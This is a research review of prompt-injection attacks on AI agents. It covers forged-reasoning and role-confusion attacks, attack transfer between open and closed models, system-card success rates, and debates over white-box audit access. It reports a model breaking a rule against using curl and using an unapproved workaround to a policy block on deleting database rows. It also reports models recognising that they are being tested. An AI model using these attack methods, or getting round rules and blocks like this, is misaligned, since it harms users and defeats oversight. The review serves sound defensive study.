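Researchers hid either an ordinary injection or one with forged reasoning in 100 web pages. Ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% across the open and closed models tested. A language model judged whether the agent had tried to send the file, even if the upload failed, so the capability confound should have little effect on these figures.

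So far this shows only that one attack works on both kinds of model. The ablations, which used a chat test with 313 harmful requests, are more informative. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. Rewording the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style of a model's reasoning cut success from 61% to 10%.

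After the rewording, the attack succeeded less often in every model, open or closed. In gpt-oss-20b, the probes showed a matching internal change, with the average probability that the forged text was the model's own reasoning falling from 79% to 29%.

The averages make the evidence for closed models look stronger than it is. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on the two open gpt-oss models and on the closed o4-mini, but only 17–52% of the time on the three GPT-5 models. The average drop was 51 points, and a model that starts at 17% cannot fall that far, so the large drops must have come mainly from the models that were easiest to attack, two of which are open.

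The table shows which models took part in each test.

| Models | Weights | Probes | Forged reasoning | 1,000 agent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Open | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct, MiniMax-M2 | Open | No | Yes | No |
| o4-mini and GPT-5 (nano, mini and full) | Closed | No | Yes | No |

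Only the two gpt-oss models link the internal evidence to the attack that reached closed models.

A more detailed ablation on gpt-oss-20b, in which the researchers removed one aspect of the style at a time, would allow a closer comparison. Normalising the sentence structure lowered success from 61% to 26%, replacing one common phrase lowered it to 42%, and changing the pronouns lowered it only to 58%. Anyone with API access could check whether the effects of these changes rank in the same order on closed models. The exact values are less certain, because the 61% starting point equals the average for all models, while the main results put gpt-oss-20b above 80%.

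### What a shared developer adds and hides

All the closed models in the study come from OpenAI, which also made gpt-oss, so gpt-oss is a better proxy for them than an unrelated model would be. OpenAI trained gpt-oss and o4-mini with the same method, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. If that training makes a model trust text that sounds like its own reasoning, both should have this weakness.

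For the same reason, the study cannot show that the weakness is general. In a longer write-up from June 2026, Ye and colleagues note that OpenAI's reasoning models had a very distinctive style, probably because of deliberative alignment. A forgery may work less well on a model whose reasoning reads more like ordinary prose. The attack succeeded 74–92% of the time on three open-weight models from other developers, so it does not depend entirely on OpenAI's training. The researchers did not probe those three models, however, and they report no results for closed models from Anthropic or Google.

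They also mention that gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles in its internal states unusually well. Every model they examined clearly distinguished the user from the assistant, but fewer had a clearly separate state for reasoning. gpt-oss-20b, which supplied most of the internal evidence, was therefore a favourable case.

Models from the same developer can also differ. GPT-5 has additional safety mechanisms, which may explain why forged reasoning worked less often on it. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-5 was better at distinguishing who was speaking, or no better at this but better protected.

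This question matters more now that the leading closed models, according to the June 2026 write-up, mostly resist forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues believe these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own but still don't identify roles correctly. They offer no measurements to support this. If they are right, role confusion remains even though the attack that revealed it now mostly fails.

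### How much a test changes the odds

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of test. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a closed model shares the mechanism found in a proxy model, and that otherwise one particular rival explanation is correct. A certain pattern of results has a probability of 0.8 if the models share the mechanism and 0.4 if the rival is correct. If the researcher observes the pattern, the probability that they share it becomes

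(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

A better test would produce a pattern that the rival makes unlikely. If the rival passes this test with a probability of only 0.1, the result is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

The researcher could instead repeat the weaker test on more closed models, assuming that either the mechanism or its rival is correct for all of them. Each model that shows the pattern doubles the odds, provided the results are independent. Three models would give odds of 8 to 1, also a probability of 0.89. But models from one developer often have similar training and may succeed or fail together. If the second and third models always behaved like the first, the probability would stay at 0.67.

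How good a test is depends on which rival explanation it is meant to rule out. One rival to role confusion is that forged reasoning works because its argument persuades the model. If so, absurd arguments should work much less well than plausible ones, and rewording the reasoning while keeping its argument should weaken the attack only a little. Ye and colleagues found the opposite in both cases, which is strong evidence against persuasion.

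Their results provide much less evidence about another rival explanation, in which a certain style of writing triggers compliance without the model mistaking who wrote the text, because rewording would ruin the attack in that case too. The probe readings from gpt-oss-20b give some reason to prefer role confusion, but there are no such readings for GPT-5.

### Newer closed models rely on different cues

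Researchers can look for misperception from outside the model by asking it who sent a message. Edelman and colleagues did this with open models and newer closed models from several developers. They put a conversation into the model's context, picked a short passage and asked the model whether the message containing it was a tool result.

The test is meant to separate two cues that a model might use to identify who sent a piece of text. One is content, such as a passage that reads like a user's request. The other is structure, meaning text that imitates the markers between messages. A model can identify the sender reliably only by using the real markers, which an attacker cannot produce. The table shows how a model using each of these three methods should respond to each kind of attack.

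| What the model relies on | Misleading content only | Imitation markers only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Anything that looks like a marker | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Real markers only | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Testing the two cues separately can show which one a model relies on. An attack that uses both works on a model that relies on either, so its success doesn't show which cue mattered.

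Of the closed models, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was fooled by imitation markers but hardly ever by misleading content. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content than by markers. The broad claim that models misjudge who is speaking therefore seems to hold for both, but the narrower claim that they judge by style fits GPT-5.4 much better than Gemini. The researchers warn that the results depend on the exact wording of the question and that a model may use different cues in other contexts.

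A model's answer about the sender is also weaker evidence than its internal states. When the researchers asked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B about injections, both named the wrong sender every time. The researchers then added a sentence to the injection telling the model to attribute everything to the tool. Gemma no longer named the wrong sender, and Qwen named it in only 25% of cases. But the modified injections still fooled both models, and the probe still flagged every one. Outsiders studying a closed model would have had only the misleading answers.

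Edelman and colleagues also tested how agents act, giving them tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark either as genuine user requests or as injections that used both cues. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the tasks when the user asked and 47.8% when they arrived as injections. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 28.6% and 29.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 was more resistant, carrying out 34.8% of the tasks as user requests and 22.0% as injections.

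Dividing one rate by the other largely removes the capability confound, because an agent that cannot do a task fails it in both conditions. We would also expect near-equal rates if the agent mistakes the injection for a real request. The evidence would be stronger if the agent refused the same tasks in both conditions, since different sets of refusals can produce the same average.

These rates come from a test that favored the attacker, who could insert text without the changes that AgentDojo normally makes to certain characters. With AgentDojo's default format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5, although both models were vulnerable with another restricted format. Testing only the default format would have wrongly suggested that Claude did not share the weakness.

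### Training can change the mechanism without stopping the attack

A closed model may once have shared a mechanism with its proxy and then lost it during further training. Edelman and colleagues reproduced this in a very small two-layer model. After ordinary training on conversations, the model relied on content, so misleading content fooled it but imitation markers did not. When they then trained it to resist misleading content, it began to rely on markers but did not distinguish real ones from imitations. The attack that combined misleading content with imitation markers therefore still worked.

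The researchers found a similar problem in a full-sized model. Qwen3.5-27B initially named the wrong sender in every attack. They trained one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers, then tested both on attacks not used in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Misleading content | Imitations of Qwen's own markers | Other imitation markers |
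|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained against misleading content | 100 | 0 | 36.2 |
| Trained against imitation markers | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Training against either kind of attack gave almost no protection against the other. An attack that combined both cues could therefore work on two versions of the same model for different reasons.

The same attack may fool an open model through its content and a newer closed model through its markers. This is a serious problem for studies that use open models as proxies for closed ones, because developers often train closed models to resist known injections. Edelman and colleagues suggest that such training may explain why leading models resist many injections but not the ones they tested. They cannot confirm this without knowing how the closed models were trained, but testing content and markers separately on each new release would at least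 show when the cues had changed.

### How well attacks transfer

Attacks found on weaker models generally transfer less well to stronger ones, but the developer also matters. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) replayed attacks found on gpt-oss-120b against closed models. The success rate was 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but at most 17.5% on two Claude models. The attacks worked no better on GPT-5 than on Gemini, even though OpenAI developed both GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b.

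Results for image attacks have changed since 2024. Researchers can use the weights of open models to calculate small changes to an image that alter how a model interprets it. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these attacks took thousands of steps to optimise and transferred less well to commercial closed models, which was one reason to study visible pop-ups instead.

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), four older methods still had a success rate of 0% on six closed models under a strict definition of success. Newer methods do much better. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five recent closed models, including three versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, compared with 45.2%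 for the best earlier method.

Newer closed models are not clearly safer than older ones. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Rates from different papers are not directly comparable because they depend on how closely the model's description must match the attacker's intended description. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) notes that success rates on the models it tested do not establish that every other model is equally vulnerable.

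The rise from 45.2% to 66.7% came from a better attack on the same five models. A low transfer rate can therefore reflect a weak attack, and the poor results of 2024 were not good evidence that closed models process images differently from open ones. The higher rates show at most that open and closed models are sensitive to similar changes to an image. They don't show that the models share a mechanism for obeying injections, because these tests typically ask a model to describe an image, and an agent that misreads an image may still take the right action.

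### A comparison for computer-use agents

The tests of role confusion all used text. The agents that Ye and colleagues attacked received web pages as tool output, and the questions about who sent a message were also about text. It is not yet known whether a model makes the same mistake about words in a screenshot. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a probe trained on text injections could not detect a visible banner.

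In their pop-up study, Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time and measured how GPT-4 Turbo responded. Researchers could run the same conditions on an open-weight agent and compare the pattern of responses. For example, an open-weight agent that often clicked blank pop-ups would probably be a poor guide to GPT-4 Turbo's behavior, since GPT-4 Turbo almost never clicked them.

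The open agent would need the same kind of input as the closed agent, and enough skill to rule out the capability gap as a confound. If their results matched, that would justify examining the open agent's internals, but only as a guide to a closed model from 2024. For a current closed agent, researchers would first have to repeat the ablations through its API.

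## Studies with privileged access to closed models

Developers of closed agents could run the experiments that outsiders cannot, because they hold the weights and can collect successful attacks on their own agents. Anthropic published injection success rates for Claude Opus 5 and an analysis of the model's internal states, but the analysis dealt with other behaviour. Independent researchers have begun to work inside these companies, though mostly on other questions.

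### Success rates in system cards

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports injection attacks on desktop and browser agents. On the desktop, an automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. In the browser, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers, with 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. All figures are for models without extra safeguards.

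| Model | Extended thinking | Desktop, attempts | Desktop, scenarios | Browser, attempts | Browser, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 7.14 | 7 of 14 | 31.5 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 6.21 | 9 of 14 | 17.8 | 60 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 2.25 | 4 of 14 | 0.93 | 9 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 6.04 | 7 of 14 | 1.01 | 7 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | On | 0.82 | 4 of 14 | 29.7 | 71 of 129 |
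| Claude Opus 5 | On | 0.54 | 1 of 14 | 3.70 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 0.39 | 1 of 14 | 4.30 | 15 of 129 |

Opus 5's desktop attack success rate of 0.54% corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attack worked 7.5% of the time. With so few scenarios, the share of similar ones in which Opus 5 is vulnerable could be anywhere from 0.2% to 34% (a 95% confidence interval for 1 of 14).

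The table also shows that Mythos 5 was more robust than Sonnet 5 on the desktop but about 30 times as easy to attack in the browser. Mythos 5 may have received different training against injections, or it may process web pages differently. Exposure cannot explain the browser results, because Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack. Skill probably doesn't explain them either, since Opus 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 on many capability tests but had a browser rate of only 3.70%.

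Extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, also had inconsistent effects. It raised the rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%, but lowered it from 17.44% to 7.03% in a separate test on coding tasks. Anthropic has the weights needed to investigate both differences, but the injection section of the card does not explain them.

Safeguards make the model's own behaviour harder for outsiders to observe. Many of Anthropic's products check the content an agent receives before the model acts on it, and a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, none of the browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic calls the checks on incoming content "probes" but does not say in the injection section whether they read the model's internal states.

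The card also compares models from different companies, using 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public endpoints, which may include extra safeguards.

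In OpenAI's own tests of the GPT-5.6 family, Sol was the easiest of the three models to attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect injection of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. In Anthropic's comparison, however, Sol was the hardest to attack, and the success rate within 15 attempts was 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

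The two companies used different attacks and tasks, and OpenAI's three rates are close together. Sol is also the most capable of the three models, so it may have completed more of the attacks it attempted in OpenAI's tests. Publishing attempt rates would help settle this and would probably reveal no trade secrets.

### What Anthropic can read inside Claude

Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for its white-box analysis of Opus 5. An autoencoder compresses data into a form from which it can approximately rebuild the original, and in an NLA that form is text. Its activation verbalizer turns the model's activations at each token into a short description. A Claude-based investigator then compared these descriptions with what the model had written, looking for contradictions and for information the model had left out. Claude also grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

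Two of the published examples show why this method could help explain injections. In one, Opus 5 was instructed not to fetch web pages with curl, a command-line tool. It used curl anyway, after arguing in its written reasoning that the rule did not apply. The NLA descriptions of its internal states included the words "deceptive" and "dishonest", which suggests that it recognised the violation.

In the other example, a policy block stopped the model from deleting database rows, and the model used a workaround without asking for permission. Just before it acted, the descriptions indicated that the user had already approved the deletion, although the transcript contains no such approval.

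These cases resemble the two explanations for a successful injection. An agent might know that an instruction came from a web page and follow it anyway, much as Opus 5 seems to have knowingly broken the rule about curl. Or it might wrongly represent the instruction as coming from the user, much as Opus 5 seems to have represented an approval the user never gave. Researchers might therefore be able to use an NLA to tell which explanation applies to a closed agent, which they often cannot do from success rates.

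Anthropic could try this on the one desktop scenario that Shade broke. With extended thinking on, about 15 attempts succeeded there and 185 failed, so researchers could compare the descriptions from successful and failed attempts at the tokens where the agent read the injection. The analysis already found cases in which the model internally classified a request or scenario as manipulation without saying so in its output. If the same classification appeared in the descriptions from successful attacks, it would suggest that the agent recognised the attack but obeyed it anyway.

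The evidence would still be incomplete. An NLA description is generated text, so it can contain details that the activation does not. Even an accurate description may cover information that the model does not use, which may have been true of the role direction that Yu and colleagues edited in Qwen-2.5-7B. To test whether the model uses the information, Anthropic would have to change the state and see whether the agent stopped obeying. In the card's examples, Anthropic only read states.

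### Why outsiders cannot check the findings

Anyone can download Qwen-2.5-7B and repeat Yu and colleagues' experiment to check for mistakes, but researchers outside Anthropic can do this with Opus 5 only if the company grants them access. The published examples also do not show how often such states occur in ordinary use, because the investigator worked on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

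Developers also decide what to publish. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

To check the Opus 5 card for omissions, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal Slack channels and asked it to compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with the staff's discussions. Mythos 5 found no misrepresentations in what it checked, but it found that the draft left out Opus 5's behaviour when directing other agents. Anthropic then revised the draft. The check did not cover the injection results, and it relied on the company's own model.

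A finding may also concern a model few people still use. The main white-box analysis used activations from an early training snapshot of Opus 5, not the version Anthropic released on July 24. Sixty days after that release, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5's successor, Claude Opus 5.5, so even a quick replication would probably have come out after the newer model.

Attack success rates can also change within months. VentureBeat reported that, in the February 2026 system card, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. That percentage equals 11 of 14, and the July card also has 14 desktop scenarios, but attacks succeeded in only one of them. If the scenarios stayed the same, the model improved greatly in five months, although changes to the attacker could account for some of the difference.

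### What government testers can see

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Opus 5 without external safety classifiers and could read the model's full written reasoning. Ordinary API customers often have neither kind of access. With both, testers can distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of its filters and look for the stage at which an agent went wrong. UK AISI used this access to study whether the model would sabotage safety research, not why prompt injections work.

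When asked, Opus 5 could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies 95% of the time. UK AISI warned that models may recognise a test and act on this without mentioning it in their written reasoning. If so, good results may not carry over to real use. The same problem could affect injection tests, because an agent that suspects a test may be more careful. Researchers would need evidence from inside the model to check this. Anthropic's NLA analysis did find many cases in which Opus 5 represented its task as a graded evaluation.

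OpenAI has made similar arrangements. It reported that UK AISI ran cybersecurity tests on its models with the cyber classifiers disabled. UK AISI and CAISI, the US centre that compared hijacking rates for DeepSeek and American models, both helped build the attack benchmark in the Opus 5 card. Such benchmarks can show which attacks work on which models, but they work only at the input level.

### Embedded evaluators

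In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

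OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model. Access to one could mean reading and changing its activations or only sending it prompts, so it is unclear from the term alone what level of explanation is possible.

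| Assessor at OpenAI | Stated access | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Whether models subvert their developers' controls |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| METR | "Agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
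| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Training runs, studied with interpretability tools |

Goodfire's work comes closest to explaining behaviour by what happens inside the model. ITPro reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. None of the four assignments is mainly about prompt injection, so even if the assessors got everything they asked for, their work might still not explain why a computer-use agent clicks a pop-up.

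Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have a narrow scope and no access to internal Slack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

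Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible and the work valuable but agrees that the programme falls short of the September pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. This condition is useful because, if Apollo found no internal sign of some behaviour, readers could at least learn whether it had been able to look for one.

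Anthropic's arrangements also raise questions about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the companies they assess.

### The dispute over deeper access

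Casper and colleagues set out the case for white-box audits in 2024. One of their arguments is that access to the weights makes it far easier to find failures, because auditors can calculate gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. If p is the probability that an agent clicks a pop-up and xᵢ is one colour value in the screenshot, then for small changes

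Δ log p ≈ Σᵢ (∂ log p / ∂xᵢ) Δxᵢ

A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 6.2 million colour values. One backward pass through the model estimates the effect of changing each value, whereas a researcher without gradients would have to vary them in separate trials. These estimates fail for large changes, such as rewording the pop-up, so researchers still need ablations as well.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, source code and internal test results. For example, auditors with this access could test whether safety training explains the virus-alert result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests on a model's final version come too late to catch problems that arise during development or internal use.

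Companies have reasons to limit access. Someone could steal the weights, a competitor could learn from training details, and an explanation of an attack could help attackers. Yu and colleagues stopped some hijackings by copying internal states between runs, and caused others with the same method. An attacker cannot edit the states of a closed model, but a published account of the state that leads to obedience might help them search for text that produces it.

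Casper and colleagues answer that companies can combine technical, physical and legal protections. Researchers could run experiments remotely on the developer's servers or work at a secure site, under contracts like those that bind financial auditors. These measures largely address theft and also reduce the risk to trade secrets, because a study of prompt injection needs the model's activations but rarely its full training data or figures on the company's computing spending.

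Misuse is harder to rule out, but a delay between finding a weakness and publishing it would give the developer time to fix it. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include such disclosure periods. Keeping mechanisms secret also has limited value, because attackers can already develop image attacks on open models that often work on closed ones.

The main weakness of on-site access is that the results are hard to replicate. If one trusted team found that a closed agent mistakes web text for the user's words, other researchers would have to trust the finding without checking it. Developers could reduce this problem by letting a second team repeat the key experiments on the same checkpoint, and by keeping that checkpoint after releasing a newer model.

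### Partial remedies

Some forms of access would help without opening the strongest models completely. Token probabilities allow more precise explanations at the input level. They also make it easier to compare agents that start from different success rates, because researchers can measure each ablation as a change in log odds:

log odds = log [p / (1 − p)]

Suppose rewording an attack lowers the chance of obedience from 60% to 20% in an open-weight agent and from 6% to 1% in a closed one. The drops are 40 and 5 percentage points, but they are almost the same in log odds (1.79 and 1.84). A researcher who looked only at percentage points might wrongly conclude that the rewording mattered much less to the closed agent. Researchers can do the same calculation with measured success rates, but estimating a rate of 1% reliably takes hundreds of trials.

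Fine-tuning through an API also works at the input level, but it lets researchers test explanations more actively. They could train a closed agent to resist misleading content and then check whether imitation markers still fool it, as Edelman and colleagues did with an open model. This would show which cues the agent uses after training, but not which internal states changed.

Shared facilities can give researchers access to the internal states of large open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs such models on its own hardware. Researchers send it code that reads or changes internal states during a run, and it returns the results. A university group can therefore study a model too large for its own GPUs. The group also avoids downloading hundreds of gigabytes of saved states, because the facility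 can apply a probe or a patch on its servers and return a few numbers per step.

Shared hardware narrows the capability gap in white-box research by letting researchers examine the best open-weight agents, which are much stronger than the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models they usually study. But a facility designed for text models would need to be extended for pop-up experiments, which require running a model that reads screenshots and keeping it connected to a live desktop for dozens of steps. The explanations would still be about an open-weight agent rather than a closed one.

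Developers of closed models can give researchers better proxies by releasing open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss allowed Ye and colleagues to study internal states in a model whose training resembled that of some closed ones. It accepts only text, so researchers cannot use it to explain why an agent clicks something in a screenshot. An open-weight model that could operate a desktop would be more useful, especially if its developer ran the same ablations on its own closed agent and published the results.

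A developer could also release the weights of an old closed agent, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This would still be risky, because old weights can reveal design choices and anyone could remove the model's safety training. But researchers could then repeat the 2024 pop-up experiments on one of the original agents, this time with access to its internal states.
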